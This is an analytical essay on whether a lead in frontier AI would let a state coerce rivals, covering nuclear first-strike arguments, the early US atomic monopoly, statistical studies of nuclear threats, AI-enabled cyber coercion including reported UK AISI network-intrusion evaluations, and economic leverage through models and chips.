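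Pimpale's example also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall, but a rival only months behind would have similar AI and could use it to make cheaper missiles. If the leader cut its costs tenfold and the rival fivefold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $200,000, so attacking would still be cheaper than defending. The example better fits a rival that has stopped developing AI, because its costs could stay high while the leader's continued to fall.

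Decoys would help the rival even if interceptors cost only $100,000. If the rival adds nine $10,000 decoys to a $1 million missile and the defences cannot tell them apart, the leader has to fire ten interceptors. The two sides then spend about the same amount, and the leader loses its ten-to-one cost advantage.

Fearon doubts that money is the main obstacle. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to work together on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. He doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Cheaper satellites and interceptors would give the leading state more ways to attack, but it still would not know whether the rival had hidden a bomb in a port.

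Fearon's argument is strongest if the rival has time to respond. The leader could hardly hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, so a rival would probably have years of warning that the defences were coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some writers also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But AI might speed up research and production so much that a rival could not build countermeasures in time. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, said such a fast takeoff could really change the calculation.

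Fearon is more convincing about the next decade or so, because nearly every part of the leading state's plan would have to work to block every way the rival could retaliate. Pimpale identifies a real danger if a rival falls years behind in both production and AI models. He also argues that more accurate missiles could let the leading state use smaller warheads with little fallout, reducing the expected deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. This could weaken humanitarian objections to an attack, but it would not help the leading state find all of the rival's submarines.

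### What winning an AI race would bring

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, determines what the winner of an AGI race can do. If AGI lets the winner disable every other state's nuclear arsenal, it could demand tribute or annex territory. Without that ability, the winner still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so a rival government considering restraint would have less to fear from losing the race.

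A state that lost an AGI race would have less influence even if its nuclear weapons still deterred attacks on its homeland. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win more proxy wars, where nuclear powers back opposing sides without attacking each other's homelands. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. If the United States lost an AGI race, its arsenal would probably still deter an invasion of American territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

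A nuclear-armed state needs to distinguish the interests it would risk nuclear war to protect from those it would not. For a state with few interests abroad, an intact second-strike force may protect most of what it values. A state with dozens of allies has more to lose, so it should pay closer attention to a rival's gains even if its own territory is safe.

### The American atomic monopoly

Between August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but its monopoly on a decisive weapon did not reliably bring concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At the London foreign ministers' conference in September 1945, however, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little.

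The Soviet Union then tightened its control over Eastern Europe. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year.

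The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious in two disputes in 1946. Soviet troops left northern Iran that year, and Moscow later stopped pressing Turkey for a role in defending the Turkish Straits. President Harry Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also more stubborn in negotiations, because Stalin did not want to look intimidated.

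The results were poor partly because the bomb was not yet decisive. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. The Soviet army could also have responded to an atomic attack by invading Western Europe. In terms of the threshold, Δ was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests, and *c* was large even though the Soviets had no bomb.

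During its early nuclear lead, the United States rarely tied the bomb to a specific demand, so the period contains few real tests of nuclear coercion. It does show that to coerce a rival, the state that first invents a powerful technology must also produce it in useful numbers, find a way to limit retaliation, and be willing to threaten its use. A state leading in AI would face the same three requirements, though it might meet them faster.

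### Counting nuclear threats

Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether nuclear weapons help states get what they want. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from another state. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig examined only crises between nuclear-armed states, testing whether the state with more warheads achieved its basic goals.

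| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 200 compellent threats | 52 observations of states in nuclear crises |
| Groups compared | Nuclear and non-nuclear states making threats | States with the larger and the smaller arsenal |
| Success rates | About 20% and 32% | 54% and 15% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed at coercion, even after controlling for other differences between cases. They argued that this is because nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing disputed territory, and using them as punishment would seriously harm the user's own interests. Kroenig also controlled for other factors, including conventional strength, but found that the state with the larger arsenal had an advantage. He argued that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks in a crisis.

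Both results can be correct because they answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied compellence, which Schelling thought was usually harder than deterrence. In the crises Kroenig studied, a state could succeed just by defending what it already had. A nuclear state might also do no better than a non-nuclear one on average, yet do better against a nuclear opponent when it has the larger arsenal.

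Both datasets have weaknesses. States choose when to make threats, and a stronger state may make bigger demands, which would lower its success rate even if its strength helped. Neither study can easily count concessions that a weaker state made before anyone threatened it. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted twice, once from each side. The larger arsenal won in 14 cases and the smaller in four. If the smaller arsenal had won three of those 14 cases, the success rates would have been 42% and 27% instead of 54% and 15%.

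Unlike nuclear superiority, a frontier AI lead might help a state seize territory or disable equipment without mass killing, which would avoid the problems that Sechser and Fuhrmann identified. It might also reduce retaliation far more than an extra thousand warheads would. None of the cases in either study clearly shows what happens when one state can disarm another nuclear power. The low success rate of past nuclear threats should therefore reassure a government only while its own second-strike force survives.

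### Rivals without nuclear weapons or a protector

An AI lead is much easier to use against a state that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to defend it. Fearon thinks AI could give early adopters real advantages in such wars, and cites the drones that helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Such a war may resemble the earlier example, where the lead raised the leading state's expected winnings by 40 and fighting reduced them by only 10, so it could demand at least 30.

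A protector can raise that cost, but only if the leader thinks it might intervene. Suppose intervention would cost the leader another 200. A 30% chance of intervention adds 60 to the expected cost of war, bringing it to 70, and the threat is no longer credible. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only 30 and the leader can still demand 10. The threat loses its credibility when the chance reaches 15%. A small state's safety may therefore depend more on whether its ally would risk its own cities than on how good the ally's AI is.

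Non-nuclear states also have ways to defend themselves. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders if both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) found that strong states often fail to coerce weak ones partly because a weak state may refuse a modest demand for fear that giving in will invite more. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991 and Serbia rejected Western terms over Kosovo in 1999, despite facing much stronger opponents, and both then suffered heavy bombing.

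A credible threat can lead to war rather than a concession, so vulnerable states have a strong reason to seek protection before a rival can use its lead. Some may seek a firmer alliance. Others may decide to build nuclear weapons, because even a small arsenal that can survive an attack would add more to the danger of attacking them than most conventional defences they could afford.

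## Cyber coercion

Nuclear weapons do little to protect a state from pressure below the level of war. Cyberattacks look like the quickest way for a leader in AI to apply such pressure, because a model that can break into networks runs on computers its owner already has, while drones and interceptors must be manufactured. Developers may not need to build the model specifically for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

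A government can also adjust a cyberattack more easily than an air strike. It can disrupt a port's computers for an afternoon without killing anyone, and stop if the rival reacts more strongly than expected. This suggests that *c*, the cost of force, is low, so the leader might be able to use even a small improvement in its odds. But this assumes that a state able to break into a rival's networks can also win concessions from it.

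### How well the models break in

UK AISI tests whether models can take over simulated company networks without human help. One of these tests, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Across ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

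UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model did better a month later. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Such systems run power stations and waterworks, so they matter more for coercion than office computers do.

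The institute had planted weaknesses in both networks. For UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it spent five months building a better-protected network with no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

| Simulated network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
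|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

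GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than the institute intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's warning that a real attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace the defenders.

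Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The test network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. UK AISI described its findings as a lower bound, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

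OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had, making it the company's first Critical classification. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

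OpenAI was judging its own product, and a claim of unusual power can be good advertising. But the company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which is some reason to take the classification seriously. An outside test also supports it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success in attacks against current commercial products rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, and from 15% to 30% on medium tasks.

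### Why access is not leverage

Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, was a use of force rather than coercion, so the attacker could keep it secret. A state that wants a concession has to reveal something about what it can do.

A state can display a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it shows a rival that it can reach the controls of a particular power grid, the rival can fix the flaw that allows access or disconnect the controls. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) call this the signalling paradox.

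Suppose a leader has one way into a rival's grid, could use it to do damage worth 30, and demands a concession worth 20. If the leader makes a vague threat, the rival might think there is a 30% chance that the access is real. It then expects damage of 9 and refuses. If the leader proves that it has access, the rival now has, say, an 80% chance of closing the way in before the attack. It then expects damage of 6 and still refuses.

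A state can lose even secret access if the rival replaces a server or changes a password for ordinary reasons. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that nobody can store a cyber weapon and be confident it will work when needed.

The target must also believe that giving in will end the danger. It cannot easily check that hackers have left its networks, since their exit is less visible than troops leaving an island. If the target makes one concession, it might soon face another demand backed by the same access.

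Criminals avoid some of these problems with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They do the damage before making a demand, so they do not have to reveal their access in advance, and they can sell the victim a key that undoes the harm. A state could copy this method, but a targeted government has more reason than a company to refuse to pay, since paying once invites other attackers. When the Conti gang disabled parts of Costa Rica's government in 2022, the country declared an emergency and did not pay.

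A state that uses a cyberattack to win a concession has to give up some of the anonymity that makes cyberattacks attractive. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though pensions and benefits continued as normal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that nobody had disclosed who was responsible. The target of such an attack loses money but doesn't learn which policy to change or whom to satisfy. An attacker could identify itself privately and deny everything in public, but the target would still know whom to punish.

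The target can also retaliate in a different form. In 2014, hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the release after the hackers threatened cinemas, but released the film online and in some cinemas about a week later. The FBI blamed North Korea, and in January 2015 the United States imposed new sanctions on the country.

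A larger attack could bring a far more dangerous response. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing "strategic-level damage". Bahrami and colleagues read this as a sign that non-nuclear weapons were approaching strategic importance. The US position also means the attacker cannot decide alone whether a cyberattack stays below the level of war. A grid attack severe enough to make a nuclear-armed government surrender something important may also make it retaliate.

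### How often cyber operations have won concessions

In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They counted 11, or about 6%, that seem to have produced a concession. The attackers usually applied diplomatic, economic or military pressure as well, so even these cases do not show that a cyberattack was enough on its own.

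Six per cent probably understates how often cyber threats work, because many of the operations were espionage or minor harassment and carried no demand. If only 50 operations carried a demand, 11 concessions would be a success rate of 22%, close to the 20% that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for military threats by nuclear states. The study is better evidence that states rarely attempt cyber coercion than that it fails 94% of the time. States with good hackers had 15 years to try it, so their reluctance is also evidence of how useful they expect it to be.

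In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested whether cyberattacks had a military effect. They compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 with records of the fighting. If the attacks had put pressure on either side's forces, the fighting should have changed after them. They found little or no such effect, and data from Syria's civil war gave similar results.

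Cyberattacks have helped armies that were already much stronger than their opponents. Bahrami and colleagues cite Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 and the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, when Caracas briefly lost electricity as US forces arrived. In both cases, soldiers achieved the aim and cyberattacks at most made their work easier. When Russia launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, Ukraine recovered quickly.

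Almost all of this evidence comes from operations that human hackers planned and carried out, so it is a weaker guide to what a state could do if it ran thousands of capable AI agents at once.

### The argument that AI removes the old limits

Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber coercion failed because people could not work fast enough or on enough targets. They draw on the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who found that hackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A rushed team has little time to study its target, so it may do too little damage or damage the wrong thing. AI agents could study thousands of systems at once, notice when a target's software changes, and find another way in.

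This would also weaken the signalling paradox, because a state could reveal one way into a rival's network and still have others. Suppose the leader in the earlier example has ten independent ways into the grid and the rival has an 80% chance of closing each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The rival now expects damage of about 27, so it is better off making the concession worth 20. If the rival's own AI raises the chance of closing each route to 98%, the expected damage falls to 5.5 and the rival can refuse. It can also refuse if one measure, such as disconnecting the controls, closes all ten.

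Repeated attacks could make temporary damage last. Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables ten electricity substations a day and engineers restore each one in 12 hours, about five are out of service at any time. If AI lets the attacker disable 100 a day, about 50 are out. To get back to five, the defender would have to cut the repair time to a little over an hour. That may be possible if the damage is to software, but not if a transformer has burnt out.

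Their best evidence comes from operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. An attack in October 2021 disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations. Iran had two years to protect them, but another attack in December 2023 disabled about 70%. In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign, attackers erased data at an Iranian bank and destroyed $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange.

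The attacks on petrol stations show that a skilled state can hit the same target twice and choose roughly when. They are weaker evidence that such attacks can coerce. Bahrami and colleagues describe the second attack as retaliation for aggression by Iran's proxies, so the first had evidently not persuaded Iran to stop supporting them. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The authors infer that keeping access to so many Iranian systems would exceed human capacity, but they acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign.

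Even bombing often fails to coerce a state effectively, and Serbia gave in over Kosovo only after 78 days of it. This casts doubt on the argument that cyberattacks will coerce effectively once AI makes them reliable and lasting. An AI-enabled cyber campaign might also have to continue for months, giving the target time to repair its systems, find allies and retaliate.

Other recent evidence supports the claim about scale but not the one about coercion. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, but said that they exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Its annual review judged AI unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A state that mainly used hackers to steal secrets may therefore use AI to steal more of them.

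### Defenders have AI too

AI systems that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier. They repaired 68%. Bahrami and colleagues also describe a Google system that discovered a flaw attackers were about to use, which led to a repair within 48 hours.

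UK AISI tried several models on its own cloud systems, and each found weaknesses worth fixing. But a basic commercial detection tool flagged none of the AI agents' activity, so a system's owner may have to replace its detection tools as well as fix its software. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on using frontier models in cyber defence, also cautions that success in a test may not carry over to daily work.

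A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model first. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Early access helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a similar model. Bahrami and colleagues doubt that defenders will act fast enough, because compliance rules and purchasing procedures slow them down. Defenders must also secure every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one.

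For coercion, however, the attacker usually needs much more than one way in. Suppose a country has ten electricity companies, each with five flaws that a rival could exploit. If defenders have an 80% chance of repairing each flaw, the chance that a company has none left is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the rival can enter nearly seven of the ten companies on average. If the chance of repair is 95%, the rival can enter just over two.

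| Share of flaws that defenders repair | Chance that the rival can enter at least one company | Chance that it can enter at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Almost 100% | 57% |
| 95% | 92% | 0.2% |

Better defence hardly reduces the chance that some company suffers an attack, but it makes a national blackout very unlikely. A blackout at one company is expensive and embarrassing, but a government would not give up territory to end it. The calculation assumes that each company's flaws are separate. If all ten use the same control software, one flaw could open every network, though repairing it could also protect them all.

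Fixing software flaws can also reduce what a leader can do to its rival. When Astra found two unknown flaws in widely used software during testing, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once they release a fix, users in every country can install it, including those in a rival state. A government that wants to preserve such flaws as weapons has to leave its own companies exposed to anyone else who finds them. The more a country depends on the same software as its rival, the greater this risk is.

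### What a cyber lead adds to the threshold

In a war, cyberattacks can raise Δ by blinding radars or delaying reinforcements for a few hours or days. That can matter when force is already almost worth its cost. Suppose the stake is 100, the leader has a 60% chance of winning and force would cost it *c* = 12. Compared with even odds, its advantage adds only 10 to its expected winnings, so it cannot make a credible threat. If cyberattacks raise its chance of winning to 65%, its advantage adds 15 and it can extract 3. If they also disrupt the rival's response enough to reduce *c* to 9, it can extract 6.

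Against a rival with a second-strike force, the same improvement achieves little, because disrupting its nuclear command systems would probably only delay retaliation.

Cyber operations are better suited to smaller disputes. Suppose two states are arguing over fishing rights worth 20, and sustained disruption raises the leader's chance of getting its way from 50% to 70%, adding 4 to its expected winnings. If the operation costs the leader 1, it can extract 3 by threatening it. If the rival would respond with sanctions that cost the leader another 5, the threat is no longer worth carrying out. Much of *c* therefore depends on the rival's response, even if the leader keeps its own spending low.

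How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly the rival can get a similar model and repair its systems. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on their usual lag of four to six months. If the rival gets a similar model after six months and then needs three months to repair its ordinary software, the flaws that the leader's current model can find there will be useful for about nine months. Any old industrial controls that the rival needs three years to replace could stay exposed for three and a half years.

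If the leader keeps improving its models, it may keep finding flaws that the rival's models miss. How long this can sustain its advantage depends on how many serious flaws remain after each round of repairs. Old software might eventually run short of them, but new software keeps adding more, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A state that gives up frontier AI development would be exposed the longest, but ordinary precautions could still reduce the harm. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual report began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC advises organizations to install fixes within hours, take systems they cannot maintain offline, and keep tested backups. The government would still have to get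 the private owners of power grids and ports to pay for this work before a rival made its first demand.

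## Economic coercion through models, chips and markets

A state with an AI lead can also put pressure on others without attacking them, by threatening to stop selling them something they need. A supplier can make this threat openly because its customer usually needs months or years to replace it, whereas a hacker who reveals a way into a power grid may lose that access. The supplier can demand more from a customer that would struggle without its products.

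### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which distinguishes two ways trade gives a state power. The supply effect is that a state can import goods, such as oil, that help it fight. The influence effect is that other states come to rely on trading with it, so it can threaten to stop.

Germany used the influence effect in the 1930s by buying farm exports from south-eastern Europe. By 1938, it bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these purchases made up less than 2% of German imports. Ending this trade would have ruined many Bulgarian farmers but hardly affected most Germans.

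Hirschman held that dependence rested on how easily each side could find other buyers and sellers. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) point out in *Economic Power in International Trade* that later researchers mostly measured the volume of trade instead. They modelled what would happen if each of the 3,160 possible pairs among 80 economies stopped trading and firms looked for new partners. In the median pair, one side's loss, as a share of its economic activity, was more than four times the other's. If Canada or Mexico stopped trading with the United States, it would lose about a tenth of its economic activity, while the United States would lose about 1% or less. These are short-run losses, since the model holds prices fixed.

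Looking at countries in pairs misses the power a state can get from authority over a hub in an economic network. Many economic networks run through a few hubs, as Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponised interdependence*. Banks around the world, for example, use the same messaging system to arrange transfers. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out (Farrell and Newman's "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (their "panopticon effect").

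To exploit a hub on its territory, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to collect information and to cut other countries off. On the internet, the United States could only collect information, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

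An AI model that people use over the internet could provide both kinds of power. The company that runs the model can close a foreign customer's account, and it can usually see what the customer asks. Its government could exploit this if the law let it order the company to close accounts or hand over records of what customers ask. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both risks.

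### What a supplier can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that economic coercion is limited because a customer will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than losing access. The supplier's power is therefore the difference between how well off the customer is while trading with it and how well off the customer would be with its best substitute.

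If foreign frontier AI adds 5% to a country's output and the best substitute adds 4%, losing access to the foreign AI costs the country 1% of that output. It would be better off refusing any demand that costs more than that, however much it relies on AI. If the substitute adds only 1%, losing access costs 4%.

The supplier also loses, because it gives up sales and the customer may retaliate. The table below uses invented figures for a great power with an output of $20 trillion and a smaller state with an output of $500 billion. The supplier's profit on AI sales to each customer equals 0.5% of that customer's output. The great power can retaliate with $300 billion of damage to the supplier, while the smaller state can do no noticeable damage.

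| Customer | Substitute adds | Customer's loss | Supplier's lost profit | Retaliation | Customer's loss minus supplier's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 4% | $200bn | $100bn | $300bn | −$200bn |
| Great power | 1% | $800bn | $100bn | $300bn | $400bn |
| Smaller state | 4% | $5bn | $2.5bn | 0 | $2.5bn |
| Smaller state | 1% | $20bn | $2.5bn | 0 | $17.5bn |

A great power with a good substitute would lose less from a cut-off than the supplier would, so it has more leverage. If the substitute is poor, the supplier can expect a concession. If the two sides split equally what they save by avoiding the cut-off, that concession is worth half the difference between their losses, or $200 billion. The smaller state would concede less than $9 billion even in the worst case. A supplier would probably ask that state for something the supplier values more than the money, such as a military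 base.

A state that wins a war can keep the territory it fought over, but a state that cuts off supply only loses a customer. It therefore needs another reason to carry out a threat to stop selling, such as warning its other customers or weakening a rival.

A cut-off can do more damage at first than these annual figures suggest, because companies need time to switch. If a country loses the full 5% for three months while its companies rewrite their software, and 1% after that, its loss over the first year is 2%. Companies that have already tested another model would lose less.

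A supplier can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships. For example, a state would refuse a demand costing 3% of its output if it stood to lose only AI models worth 1%. It might give in if it would also lose access to chips and the supplier's banks, worth 1.5% each, because its total loss would then be 4%.

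Past sanctions were a mixed success at best. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Robert Pape reviewed those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He rejected the rest mostly because he thought force or something else had produced the result. Both counts probably miss many cases in which a threat alone was enough. The political scientist David Baldwin objected to the usual test of full compliance, which targets almost never meet. According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), he thought the result should be compared with what would have happened otherwise.

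### Slowing a rival or demanding something

When a state withholds goods only to slow a rival down, that is denial rather than coercion, because it works without the rival having to decide anything. In a history of economic warfare, Harrison describes how blockading states once tried to stop an enemy's exports to keep it from earning gold to pay for war. By the two world wars, they had turned to stopping its imports, which directly reduced what it had to fight with.

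Denying a rival chips can conflict with using them to coerce it. Suppose withholding chips is worth $500 billion to the supplier after subtracting lost sales, and the rival would make concessions worth at most $200 billion to get them. The supplier would refuse, so the rival has no reason to offer concessions and is better off spending the money on making its own chips. If the supplier gains little from the cut-off itself, the rival can more easily believe that trade will resume once it complies, though it may doubt that the supplier will carry out the threat.

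### Access to frontier models

The United States could not get much from China by withholding finished AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer their services there, and China's own models are only months behind.

Chinese developers would lose something if they could no longer train on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they affect the later stage of training that labs use for updates between major releases. Moonshot, one of the developers, denies that its Kimi K3 owed its gains to distillation and credits changes in the model's design. If American companies have slowed Chinese labs by protecting their models, that is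 denial rather than coercion, because the companies have not offered to relax the protection in exchange for anything.

Smaller states and allies are more exposed, as they discovered on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

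Anthropic, which agreed to additional safeguards, is the only party known to have made a concession. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That fits the substitute calculation, but the new safeguards alone may explain why the restriction did not last. The episode showed that Washington can cut off foreign users very quickly. It also showed that doing so harmed the supplier, since American customers lost the models too.

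TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks* reports that one of the two models remained restricted after June to a small number of approved American organizations. A foreign bank can draft its reports with an older model and hardly notice the difference, but an older model is a worse substitute for finding flaws in its own software, because attackers may have a newer one. Access to the best cyber models may therefore be one of the more valuable things a leading state can offer or refuse an ally.

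Because the United States and China both supply AI models, each limits what the other can demand of countries that need them. A country that can choose between two suppliers loses only the difference between them when one cuts it off. If the American lead in models grew, that difference would grow, and so would American leverage over countries with no frontier AI of their own. Open-weight models add some protection because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, though developers could still keep later versions to themselves. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reports that both Washington and Beijing increasingly want a say in who may use frontier models.

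### Domestic AI as protection

A government can reduce its dependence by improving its substitute. Suppose foreign AI adds 5% to a country's output and its best substitute adds 1%. A domestic programme that raises the substitute's contribution to 3% reduces the most the country can lose in a cut-off from 4% to 2%. If the programme costs 0.5% of output a year and brings no other benefit, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a cut-off, or of an equally costly demand, is above 25%. Keeping a downloaded open-weight model ready to run would cost far less and might provide much of the same protection.

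Several governments had begun investing before the June cut-off. In March 2024, India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The TechRadar article claims that some governments have sped up since June, but it gives no figures, and its author runs a cybersecurity company.

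These programmes may replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. A European computing centre full of Nvidia chips can run a European model whatever Washington decides, but its operators will still need American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

Clayton and colleagues also found that countries tend to build too much protection when each acts alone. Every country that turns to a smaller domestic system makes the shared one less useful for the rest. In their basic model, full separation leaves every country worse off than if none had used coercion or needed protection.

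A small alternative supply may be enough to weaken coercion, because a supplier's power falls sharply once it no longer controls nearly all of an input. Clayton and colleagues compare controlling 95% of an input with controlling 85%. The supply outside the supplier's control triples, from 5% to 15%. If a country's hospitals and armed forces need a tenth of what it normally uses, it could meet only half of that need in the first case and all of it in the second.

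A dominant supplier can therefore gain by promising to use coercion less, because customers who believe the promise will keep buying and the supplier will keep its leverage for the cases that matter most to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* made a practical version of this argument ten days after the June order. It warned that restrictions on advanced models were damaging American cybersecurity, and that Washington needed to keep its allies' support and maintain trust in American AI.

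### Chips and computing power

Advanced chips are harder to replace than models, because a rival can't download them. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting access to chips remotely. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China.

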